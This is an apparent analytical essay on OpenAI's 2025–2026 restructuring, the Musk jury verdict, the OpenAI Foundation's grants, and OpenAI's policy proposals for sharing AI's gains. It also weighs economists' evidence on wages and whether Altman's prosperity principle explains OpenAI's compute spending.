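Musk's 2018 email supports OpenAI's claim that it needed capital. OpenAI also wrote in its March 2024 post that Musk had wanted majority ownership and control of a for-profit version himself. This evidence doesn't rule out that the founders also hoped to get rich, or show that Musk agreed to the structure they eventually chose.

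On 18 May 2026, after about three weeks of trial, nine jurors unanimously found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported that the case ended before jurors could consider its merits.

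Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The verdict removed a large legal threat to the new structure and made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

### What the Foundation shares, and with whom

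When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for AI resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending from the $25 billion.

The Foundation gave only about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those interests consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

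Spending rose quickly in 2026. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that researchers anywhere can use. In October, the Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, which could choose any company's AI tools or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

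That meets the March target early, if approved grants count as investment. But it is only 0.6% of the $167 billion, and at $1 billion a year the original pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year. Whether or not that rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation, it is a useful comparison, and 5% would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation has fair reasons to be slower, since its wealth is almost entirely in shares of an unlisted company and it has had little time to hire people who can judge grants.

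The programme closest to shared prosperity has become less visible. In March, Taylor named "jobs and economic impact" among the areas the $1 billion would support and promised "substantial resources" for it. By the autumn, the OpenAI Foundation's website listed three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Jobs and economic impact was not among them, though some grants under these headings may still help workers.

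If the Foundation divided its $167 billion equally among the world's 8.2 billion or so people, each would get roughly $20, once. Even if only American adults shared it, each would get less than $700, compared with the $13,500 a year that Altman projected in 2021 from his American Equity Fund. A dataset that leads to a treatment for Alzheimer's disease could be worth far more to people than $20, and it would also fit the hopes for new science expressed in the principle.

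But the people the Foundation is supposed to benefit have no right to a payment. Its directors, whom they don't elect, decide what to fund and can change their minds as long as they stay within the mission. Under Altman's 2021 plan, every adult citizen would have owned shares and could have sold them or lived on the dividends. The attorneys general can sue the Foundation on the public's behalf, but they would have to show that it had broken its duties, which is much harder than establishing a shareholder's claim to a dividend.

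The Foundation's stake also ties its giving to OpenAI's profits. If OpenAI passes its savings on to users through lower prices, its shares may be worth less and the Foundation will have less to give, unless the lower prices bring in enough extra business. If OpenAI keeps the savings, the Foundation gets richer while users pay more. On the October 2025 percentages, the Foundation would own about a quarter of any extra profit and Microsoft, employees and other investors would own the rest, whereas the full value of a price cut goes to the people who buy AI.

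## Early 2026: proposals for sharing the gains and what economists find

On 6 April 2026, twenty days before Altman wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models", OpenAI proposed some in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper introduced 20 ideas for preparing society for superintelligence, 11 about the economy and nine about safety. OpenAI called them "intentionally early and exploratory". It compared the coming change to industrialisation, after which the New Deal gave Americans new labour protections and a social safety net. It admitted that the gains from AI might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

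### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* and The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describe how the measures would work. OpenAI was less clear about who would pay, so several entries in the last column are inferences.

| Measure | How it would work | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | A national fund invests in AI companies and other firms, and citizens receive the returns | Left open |
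| Tax changes | Higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, perhaps also on automated work | Investors and companies |
| Portable benefits | Workers keep their healthcare, pension and training when they change jobs | Employers, workers or taxpayers, depending on the design |
| Adaptive safety nets | Cash, training and wage insurance expand automatically when disruption passes a threshold | Taxpayers |
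| Right to AI | Everyone can get a basic level of AI free or at low cost, with training | Taxpayers, AI companies or both |
| Efficiency dividends | Employers turn savings from AI into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours | Employers |

OpenAI also suggested trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, which employers would make permanent if productivity held up. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without cutting pay raises the hourly wage by 25%, so workers would have to produce 25% more per hour for the employer to break even.

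The tax proposal responds to a weakness in public finance. OpenAI warned that AI could erode the tax base for programmes such as Social Security and Medicaid, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). American employers and workers together pay payroll taxes of 15.3% on ordinary wages. If a company replaces an employee who earned $60,000 with software, the government loses $9,180 a year in payroll tax, plus the employee's income tax. It may recover some of this by taxing the company's higher profits, but a company that invests heavily can often deduct much of that spending and owe little.

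A tax on automated work would make AI more expensive to use, which conflicts with Altman's wish to make it cheap. Taxes on profits or capital gains would affect the price of each token less, though they might discourage some investment. Politics is the bigger obstacle. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, noted that neither President Trump nor the Republican Congress seemed to have much interest in regulating AI.

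### Data centres as an egalitarian project

On the day OpenAI released the paper, Altman repeated his 2024 warning that scarce AI would mostly serve the rich, in a discussion recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). He said the richest people and companies would bid up the price of compute, so building more data centres "is actually a very egalitarian initiative". Another remark in the discussion was that wider access would take "new economic models or much cheaper inference", similar to the two conditions in the universal prosperity principle.

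Altman is right that scarcity favours the rich. If 100 buyers each want a chip and there are only ten, the ten who can pay most will get them. With 50 chips, many more people get one. But Altman also said that demand for cheap, capable AI is effectively "uncapped", and that he doubted OpenAI would ever have enough compute. If rich buyers' demand grows as fast as capacity, the price might not fall and poorer buyers may still go without. Part of the added capacity would then have to be reserved, for example through a free allowance for everyone.

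OpenAI and Altman also differed about how much AI people need. In the paper, OpenAI wrote that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", only on access to AI that is useful and affordable. Altman told the audience that he wanted to put "the real deal, high compute valuable services" into many people's hands. Governments could provide the basic version fairly cheaply, but Altman's version needs huge amounts of infrastructure.

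### The public wealth fund

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the full proposal for the fund. The fund would hold "diversified, long-term assets", but OpenAI left "how to best seed the Fund" to policymakers and AI companies.

Who pays for the fund depends on how it gets its first shares. If it takes new shares as a tax, as Altman proposed in 2021, or receives them as a donation from a company, the existing shareholders pay by owning a smaller part of the company. If the government buys shares at the market price, taxpayers pay, and citizens gain only if the shares earn more than it cost to raise the money.

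In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its valuation of the stake on the March funding round. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and the goal was for other AI companies to give similar stakes. Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's April paper, according to a CNBC report cited by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI therefore did not think up the public wealth fund just for that paper.

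Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own far more. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of large AI companies (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Roll Call (2026) reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans. Sanders expected the sovereign wealth fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, or just over $1,000 per person, according to Newsday.

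The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, compares the plan with Alaska's oil-financed Permanent Fund, which held over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund held about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per American, while OpenAI's 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American. At a 5% payout, OpenAI's stake would pay each person about $6 a year.

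Public ownership also creates a political problem, because it gives the government a conflict of interest. A government that owns part of OpenAI makes money when OpenAI releases a profitable model, but it may also have to decide whether that model is too dangerous to release. Axios raised this concern, and Tom's Hardware reported the offer only days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic might be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the fund would "enroll every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund". A broadly diversified fund would reduce this problem, because citizens would depend less on any one company's success.

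### "Regulatory nihilism" and the lobbying record

Most of the critics quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) liked some of the ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind, but called the company "the most interested party" in the debate. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard nearly all of the ideas in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. She thought they lacked a mechanism for putting them into practice.

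Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was harsher, writing that the proposals are such large changes to society that they won't simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. On that reading, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". In other words, a company can look constructive by talking about a distant New Deal while it resists rules that legislators could pass this year. Leicht said a better version would direct the industry's political money and lobbying skill towards this agenda.

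OpenAI came closest to an answer in August, with *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It announced grants for 14 independent projects, chosen from more than 400 applications, and wrote that technology companies should not make these choices alone. The Tax Foundation will study how to tax an economy with more AI and less wage income. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes. The grants address Feliz's complaint better than Leicht's, because research can supply mechanisms but won't get a tax through Congress. They also total only $1 million, about $71,000 per project, plus credits for using OpenAI's models.

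By then OpenAI had shortened its list. In its June policy agenda, it kept the public wealth fund and three other economic measures but did not mention the four-day week or a tax on automated labour. OpenAI named three state laws or bills it supported on safety, but none on sharing wealth.

Its lobbying record on these measures is mixed:

- **Taxes.** Less than six months before it suggested higher taxes on capital, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit to AI data centres. A commentary, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, argued that the government should support AI only on terms that reflect the public interest. A company can consistently want cheap construction and high taxes on later profits, but OpenAI asked for the tax credit in much more specific terms.
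- **Public compute.** In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. Salvaggio sees this as opposition to the access OpenAI now recommends. But according to Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, OpenAI argued that the bill threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers out of the state, which sounds like an objection to its safety rules.
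- **Political spending.** Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. OpenAI endorsed that act in June. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the April paper a genuine improvement, hoped OpenAI would stop attacking politicians for pushing policies it now supported.

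Nemitz also objects that companies would contribute to the wealth fund voluntarily, whereas the New Deal imposed binding obligations on them. The 5% offer partly answers this, since OpenAI was apparently willing to give up something worth billions. But the company would choose the size of its contribution and could ask for favourable treatment in return.

### How cheap AI could raise or lower wages

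Even if governments adopted none of these measures, cheap AI could spread prosperity by raising wages or cutting the cost of living, but economists disagree about how large either effect would be.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects modest gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a simple formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over or assists × average cost saving on those tasks

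Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With a cost saving of about 14% on each, productivity would rise by only about 0.66% over the decade.

The formula can be used to test Altman's emphasis on cost. If AI became so cheap that companies used it for every task it could affect, the gain would be 20% × 14%, or 2.8%, which is about four times as much but still small. To transform living standards, AI would therefore have to do many more tasks, or do them much better, as well as cost less.

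Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots, so they are probably too low now. OpenAI wrote in April that leading systems had progressed from doing tasks that take people minutes to doing tasks that take hours. If AI took over half of all tasks and saved 40% on each, the same formula would give a gain of about 20%. His estimate also leaves out major scientific discoveries, on which Altman places much of his hope.

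In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled what happens to wages if AI improves until it can do everything people do. They treat work as a set of tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Wages can rise while some valuable tasks still need people, because machines make everything else cheap and plentiful. If machines can eventually do all the tasks, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation pushes people out of tasks faster than the economy accumulates the capital that would make their remaining work valuable.

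The reason is competition. If AI can do a bookkeeper's work equally well for $5 an hour, a company has little reason to pay a person $30. If cheaper compute brings the price of AI down to $1, the most a bookkeeper can charge for the same work falls too. A plumber whose work AI can't do may earn more, because customers who save on bookkeeping can spend more on plumbing. Most workers therefore gain from cheap AI when they buy what it produces and lose when they sell the same thing.

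Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if AI and robots can replace workers completely, the people who save most will come to own a growing share of all wealth. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine earns less. This limits how much richer people can get by saving. With full automation, owners could keep reinvesting their profits in more machines without having to hire anyone.

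Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and one family reinvests all of its returns while another spends half. The first family's fortune grows 10% a year and the second's grows 5%, so the ratio between them doubles about every 15 years. A family with no capital falls further behind both. Trammell and Patel favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, preferably coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid the taxes by moving their capital.

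Their argument depends on machines replacing nearly all human work. If people keep paying for human teachers, nurses or musicians, workers will still earn some of the income. Rich families may also spend their money, give it away or divide it among many heirs. The essay is about people's share of wealth, which can shrink while their living standards improve.

### The case for consumers

The optimistic case is that competition passes most of the gains from new technology to buyers. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created after the Second World War. If AI follows that pattern, customers will get nearly all of the value, so it matters less who owns the AI companies.

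Early evidence for AI points the same way. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted an average of about $98. For some 82 million users over 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in revenue for the main providers. People gave these values in an online experiment, and the total doesn't subtract losses such as those of a translator whose clients switched to a chatbot.

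How much this helps most households depends on what they spend money on. If a family spends 10% of its budget on things that AI makes free, it could buy all the same things with 10% less income, but a larger drop in income would leave it worse off. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the April forum that superintelligence could make it much cheaper to provide everyone with food, shelter, electricity and healthcare. Savings on these would be worth far more to a poor family than a cheap chatbot, but those savings also depend on land, equipment and the number of nurses.

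### What a fund would have to own

A hypothetical economy shows how much redistribution the pessimistic scenarios would require. It produces 100 units of goods and services, with 60% of the income going to workers and 40% to owners of capital. AI then raises output by 50%, to 150, but labour's share falls to 40%. Workers still get 60, so the whole gain goes to owners, whose income rises from 40 to 90. Because these are units of real output, the figures already include the effect of cheaper goods.

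Now suppose a public fund owns part of every business and pays all of its profits to people who live on wages:

| Share of all capital the fund owns | Fund pays out | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 64.5 |
| 28% | 25 | 85 |
| 33% | 30 | 90 |

The fund would have to own about 28% of all capital to give workers half of the 50-unit gain, and a third to restore their original 60% share of income. It would have to own more if it reinvested half of its profits or also paid dividends to wealthy owners.

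A fund that held shares only in AI companies would receive much less. Suppose those companies earn 20 of the 90 units, and the other 70 go to landlords, banks, shops and other firms that use AI. A fund with half of every AI company would then receive 10 units, and one with 5% would receive one unit. This is a good reason for the fund to invest in companies that adopt AI as well, as OpenAI suggests. But OpenAI can offer only its own shares, and someone would have to pay for shares in the other companies.

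Sanders's fund would pay out about $350 billion a year, or around 1% of American output. In the invented economy, restoring labour's share takes 30 of 150 units, or 20%. So even his 50% tax is far too small for the worst scenarios, though it could be a reasonable start if the effects are closer to Acemoglu's.

### Who uses AI and who gains from it

OpenAI can fairly say that access is already broad, since ChatGPT had 1 billion users by August 2026. OpenAI also reported in June that more of them earned under $100,000 than over it, which it described as "mirroring the broader global workforce". But only a small minority of the world's workers earn more than $100,000, so most of a product's users could earn less than that even if it mainly served the well-off.

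Studies find that AI use is much higher in richer countries. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had widened from 9.8 percentage points to 10.6 in six months. Microsoft based its estimates on anonymised data on its devices, adjusted for each country's population and internet access. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use of its Claude models per person.

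ChatGPT may be spreading more evenly. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's records, using software to classify conversations without a person reading them. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower base. Educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

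User counts also don't show how much computing power each person can afford, a limit that The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output* pointed out. Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes and a company that runs AI programmers all day may each count as one user.

Evidence on pay is less encouraging. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official job and pay records. AI users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the researchers found no significant change in earnings or hours through 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. In its October 2025 workforce blueprint, OpenAI (2025) cited a Stanford study that found some evidence of fewer jobs for young professionals in the work AI does best. Both findings could be right, since employers may hire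 fewer beginners without changing the pay of existing staff. Retraining may not be enough to help. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* acknowledges that traditional programmes have "mixed evidence".

AI can help weaker workers most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer-support staff in stages, which let the researchers compare staff who had it with those still waiting. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more.

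But Nicholas Otis and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a randomised trial that gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The support staff received suggestions for routine problems that their company had solved many times, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which advice to follow. The adviser was free, so cheaper compute would not have helped the owners who did worse.

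## April 2026: publication and the after-the-fact reading

Altman published the five principles on Sunday 26 April 2026. Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit began the next day, and that night the Wall Street Journal reported Friar's doubts about paying for compute. Suspicion of OpenAI's motives was already common. Three weeks earlier, Goldman had quoted a critic who called the company's industrial policy paper a cover for avoiding regulation. Most journalists who covered the principles also looked for something OpenAI was trying to defend, but they disagreed about what it was.

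### What the press thought OpenAI was defending

The Decoder wrote that the principles "also serve as a rationale for some of OpenAI's more unconventional business moves". It named the three that Altman had listed himself: the compute purchases, vertical integration and data centres around the world. This claim is fairly mild, since a rationale can be true and The Decoder does not accuse OpenAI of making these decisions for other reasons. The stronger after-the-fact reading, that the belief had little to do with the decisions, goes beyond what The Decoder wrote.

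The Decoder's article is more critical of Altman's position on decentralization. He wants people to hold power over superintelligence "in a decentralized way", but by this he means user access, not a choice of competing providers. The article points out that OpenAI could then remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralization.

In March, Altman told an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. His comparison shows the problem, because when one company owns all the pipes in a town, residents can all have running water but have no other supplier if the company raises its price or cuts them off.

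Altman expects OpenAI to have rivals. In October 2025 he told Stratechery that he didn't think AI would be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it". When OpenAI proposed dropping its profit cap in May 2025, it said the cap no longer made sense in "a world of many great AGI companies". Commenters discussing *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025) picked out that line, and one replied that OpenAI would say this whatever it believed, since it made the cap easier to remove and reduced suspicion of monopoly. But the April post does not rely on competition to spread power or keep prices down.

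Keegan suggested in *Altman*, a Sherwood News article, that OpenAI might be defending its decision to put ads in its products. On this view, rivals such as Anthropic offer a meagre free service and keep their best tools for paying customers, while OpenAI can give everyone powerful AI only if advertisers help pay for it.

The post never mentions advertising, but Keegan's guess is well supported. At the BlackRock summit on 11 March, Altman gave an early version of the same passage. "OpenAI does a lot of things that look weird," he said, and his two examples were spending on infrastructure before the revenue arrived and "new business models like ads", which he said might not be the most profitable choice. By 26 April he had dropped ads from his list, though "and much more" could include them.

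Keegan also thought Altman was acknowledging public unease about data centres. That is plausible, since Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that Altman had addressed growing scepticism about AI at the March summit. The opposition grew after the post, and by the end of August it had rattled Altman, according to *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026). But the principle offers little to somebody who objects to a data centre next door. Altman tells them the data centre will help make everyone prosperous, but he doesn't discuss noise, electricity bills or who gets the tax revenue.

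Harvey emphasised the timing of the post most, but none of the three stories he connected to the post was about spending. Two weeks before the post, OpenAI had updated its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. The New Yorker had published an investigation that included allegations of Altman misleading the board about safety. The day before the post, Altman had apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a gunman carried out a mass shooting in February. OpenAI had banned the gunman's ChatGPT account months before the attack but had not told the police.

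These stories gave Altman reasons to publish something about accountability that weekend, but they don't explain why OpenAI had bought so much compute the year before. The Decoder thought he was probably also responding to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested that his stand against concentrated power could be a reaction to political pressure and the threat of regulation. With so many possible triggers in a few months, we can't tell from the date alone which ones mattered.

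### Comparisons with the Charter

Several outlets compared the post with OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Business Insider, in an article that Index.vn (2026) reposted, counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new post. It also found the new commitments vaguer, with fewer promises about OpenAI's own conduct and more suggestions for everyone else.

The biggest omission was the Charter's promise that if a project with good values and a serious approach to safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Desmarais (2026) noted in a Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, that the new post has nothing similar. But OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it had not formally withdrawn the promise.

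Some of the coverage misdescribed the post. Desmarais wrote that OpenAI was asking governments to consider new economic models and to develop technology that would make AI infrastructure cheaper. Altman asks governments to do only the first. His second condition begins "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure", and in the next paragraph he uses "we" for OpenAI's own purchases. He may have meant to include OpenAI's partners or the rest of the industry, but he doesn't assign the job to governments. If the job were theirs, the principle would give OpenAI no reason to buy the compute itself.

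Business Insider blurred the same point by writing that "the world" needs the infrastructure. It also claimed that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone, citing Altman's remark about trading "some empowerment for more resilience". But resilience in the post is about AI's risks, which have little to do with beating Anthropic. According to heise, Altman suggested that high energy use might seem at odds with a decentralized future. The post doesn't mention energy use, and Altman says the amount of compute looks weird relative to OpenAI's revenue.

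### Does the reading cover the recapitalization?

None of these articles presents the principle as a justification for the recapitalization. Readers could easily get that impression, because The Decoder's headline refers to "business decisions" in general and Altman's "and much more" has no obvious limit.

Improve the News came closest to such a claim when it presented two opposing "narratives" about the Musk trial. The first was an accusation that OpenAI removed the profit cap and other protections during jury selection, and the second was a defense that its goal is universal prosperity. Neither was attributed to a named critic, and the first was wrong about the date, because OpenAI had removed the cap the previous October.

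Startup Daily's September 2024 critique of "The Intelligence Age" came closer in substance. Startup Daily said that Altman had "much to gain from hype" while OpenAI was raising billions, pitching huge data centres and "ditching its nonprofit roots". The critique connects talk of prosperity with OpenAI's change of structure, but it appeared 19 months before the principle existed.

Nobody prominent seems to have extended the reading to the recapitalization. The argument would also be weaker there, because OpenAI had already said plainly that it needed the money. Altman repeated this in his testimony in May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and raising money was also the main goal according to an analysis published by The Fletcher School. The principle could support the recapitalization indirectly, since ordinary shares help to pay for the data centres, but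 OpenAI did not need the principle to justify it.

### The purchases came first

Three questions can test the after-the-fact reading of the compute purchases. Did OpenAI decide to buy the compute before it published the principle? Did Altman hold the belief before those decisions? Is the principle consistent with any level of spending?

The answer to the first question is clearly yes. OpenAI announced its agreements with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in 2025, and people soon asked about them. That autumn, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Briefly's *Sam Altman shuts down question about how OpenAI can commit to spending* reported that Altman's reply included the word "Enough".

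Gerstner wanted to know how OpenAI would pay for the compute. Altman explained in April why OpenAI wanted it, so although the principle looks like a calmer response to Gerstner, it doesn't answer his question.

Publishing the principle after the investment decisions does little by itself to show that OpenAI invented the reason afterward. People normally explain a decision after they make it, and Altman does not claim to have written the principle first. Documents from before the decisions would be much better evidence of OpenAI's reasons than the publication date.

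### The belief is older than the deals

Altman had called for cheap, widely available AI several times before Stargate was announced. In May 2024 he was already hoping for intelligence "too cheap to meter", and that September, four months before the announcement, he argued that AI would mostly serve the rich unless somebody built enough infrastructure.

Altman's wish to build on a huge scale is slightly older than either statement. Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor* recalled his multi-trillion-dollar chip plan of February 2024. In the public record, the ambition therefore appears first, the argument about access a few months later, and the deals after both, though that record can't show which came first in his mind.

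Altman also appears to have been thinking about cost while OpenAI was still signing contracts. Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* summarises a livestream from October 2025, six months before OpenAI published the principle. In it, he put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or roughly $47 billion per gigawatt. He said he would like to get the cost down to about $20 billion over the equipment's five-year life. If he meant the cost of each gigawatt, as seems likely, that is a reduction of 57%. He called it an aspiration and set no deadline.

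In March 2026 Altman described OpenAI's own chip in similar terms, calling it "not necessarily the fastest inference chip, but the cheapest inference chip", according to Rev. This fits the passage in the April post about "vertically integrating to lower costs". OpenAI had barely mentioned cost when it announced the chip with Broadcom, so its emphasis had shifted. Still, cheap inference was already a design goal before Altman published the principle.

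The March speech is useful for another reason. It contains almost the whole "look weird" argument, so Altman did not devise that argument during the week of the trial. But he changed it in two ways before he published it:

| | BlackRock summit, 11 March | *Our principles*, 26 April |
|---|---|---|
| The belief behind the spending | "abundance of intelligence" | "universal prosperity" |
| Examples of what looks weird | Infrastructure spending ahead of revenue; ads | Compute purchases; vertical integration; data centres worldwide |

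The first change is important. OpenAI sells intelligence, so a belief in abundant intelligence is an ordinary commercial belief, like a steelmaker's belief in abundant steel. Attributing the investment to a belief in universal prosperity is a much larger claim about motives. Altman had already worried in March that scarce AI would go to the rich, so the concern for other people wasn't new in April. But he had presented helping them as a benefit of the spending, and now he presented it as the reason. I would expect a skilled communicator to make that sort of change, and it gives critics a better argument than the date does.

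### What the principle would rule out

The third question matters because a long-held belief can still explain very little. Altman says that OpenAI needs "huge amounts" of infrastructure, which could describe any large number. The principle is compatible with both the $1.4 trillion of November 2025 and the lower figure that OpenAI gave investors three months later, and would also be compatible with half or double either figure.

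In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing under certain conditions, and gave as a typical trigger another project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A prosperity principle with a similar commitment might bar OpenAI from signing more contracts unless the cost of a gigawatt fell below $30 billion by a certain date. Altman already had a figure of $20 billion he could have used. The only trade-off he names is between empowerment and resilience, so he doesn't say what OpenAI would do if buying more compute threatened its ability to pay its bills.

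TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* complained that principles should be clear and emphatic, and that OpenAI's give it more room for manoeuvre than before. Harvey took nearly the opposite view, writing that the post sets a standard "specific enough to evaluate". Both are partly right. The principle does restrict how OpenAI can distribute AI. If the company ended free access, or permanently kept its best models for itself and a few rich customers, it would clearly break its promise to put powerful AI "into the hands of everyone".

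It does not restrict spending in the same way, so it does not explain why OpenAI planned for 26 gigawatts, rather than five or 50, with its three chip suppliers.

### Other explanations for the spending

The most obvious reason is demand, which Altman cited more often than any other in 2025. In March he said that OpenAI wanted to escape from "always being capacity constrained". He said companies in India had asked how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it, and joked that they wouldn't let him leave the room until he agreed.

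MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*, written by an outside investment analyst, found Altman's account of future demand reasonable but thought token prices were much harder to predict. It cited the gene-sequencing company Illumina as a warning that demand can grow quickly without making the supplier richer. Sequencing has become far cheaper, which should have led people to do much more of it, yet the analyst expected Illumina's revenue to be about the same in 2026 as in 2021.

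OpenAI also treats compute as a direct source of revenue. Friar has said that one gigawatt brings in roughly $10 billion a year, according to The AI Corner. That is $50 billion over five years. If a gigawatt cost $47 billion, as Altman's livestream implied, OpenAI would have only about $3 billion of that left for all other expenses, compared with $30 billion if a gigawatt cost $20 billion. On these rough figures, OpenAI would have a strong financial reason to want cheaper infrastructure even without its commitment to universal prosperity.

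Friar's forecasting method makes the revenue argument less convincing than it looks. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* reports that she builds the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 from expected customers and prices, but bases those for later years largely on the compute OpenAI has already bought. A 2030 forecast made this way can't independently justify buying the compute, because it assumes that OpenAI will find customers for it.

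Competition may be the strongest commercial explanation. At the BlackRock summit, Altman predicted that the scientific principles behind AI would become well known and "fit on a T-shirt". He expected companies to differ in other ways, perhaps most in "who has the infrastructure and how much of it". If rivals can build a similar model, a company's data centres may be the advantage they take longest to copy. By then, OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard.

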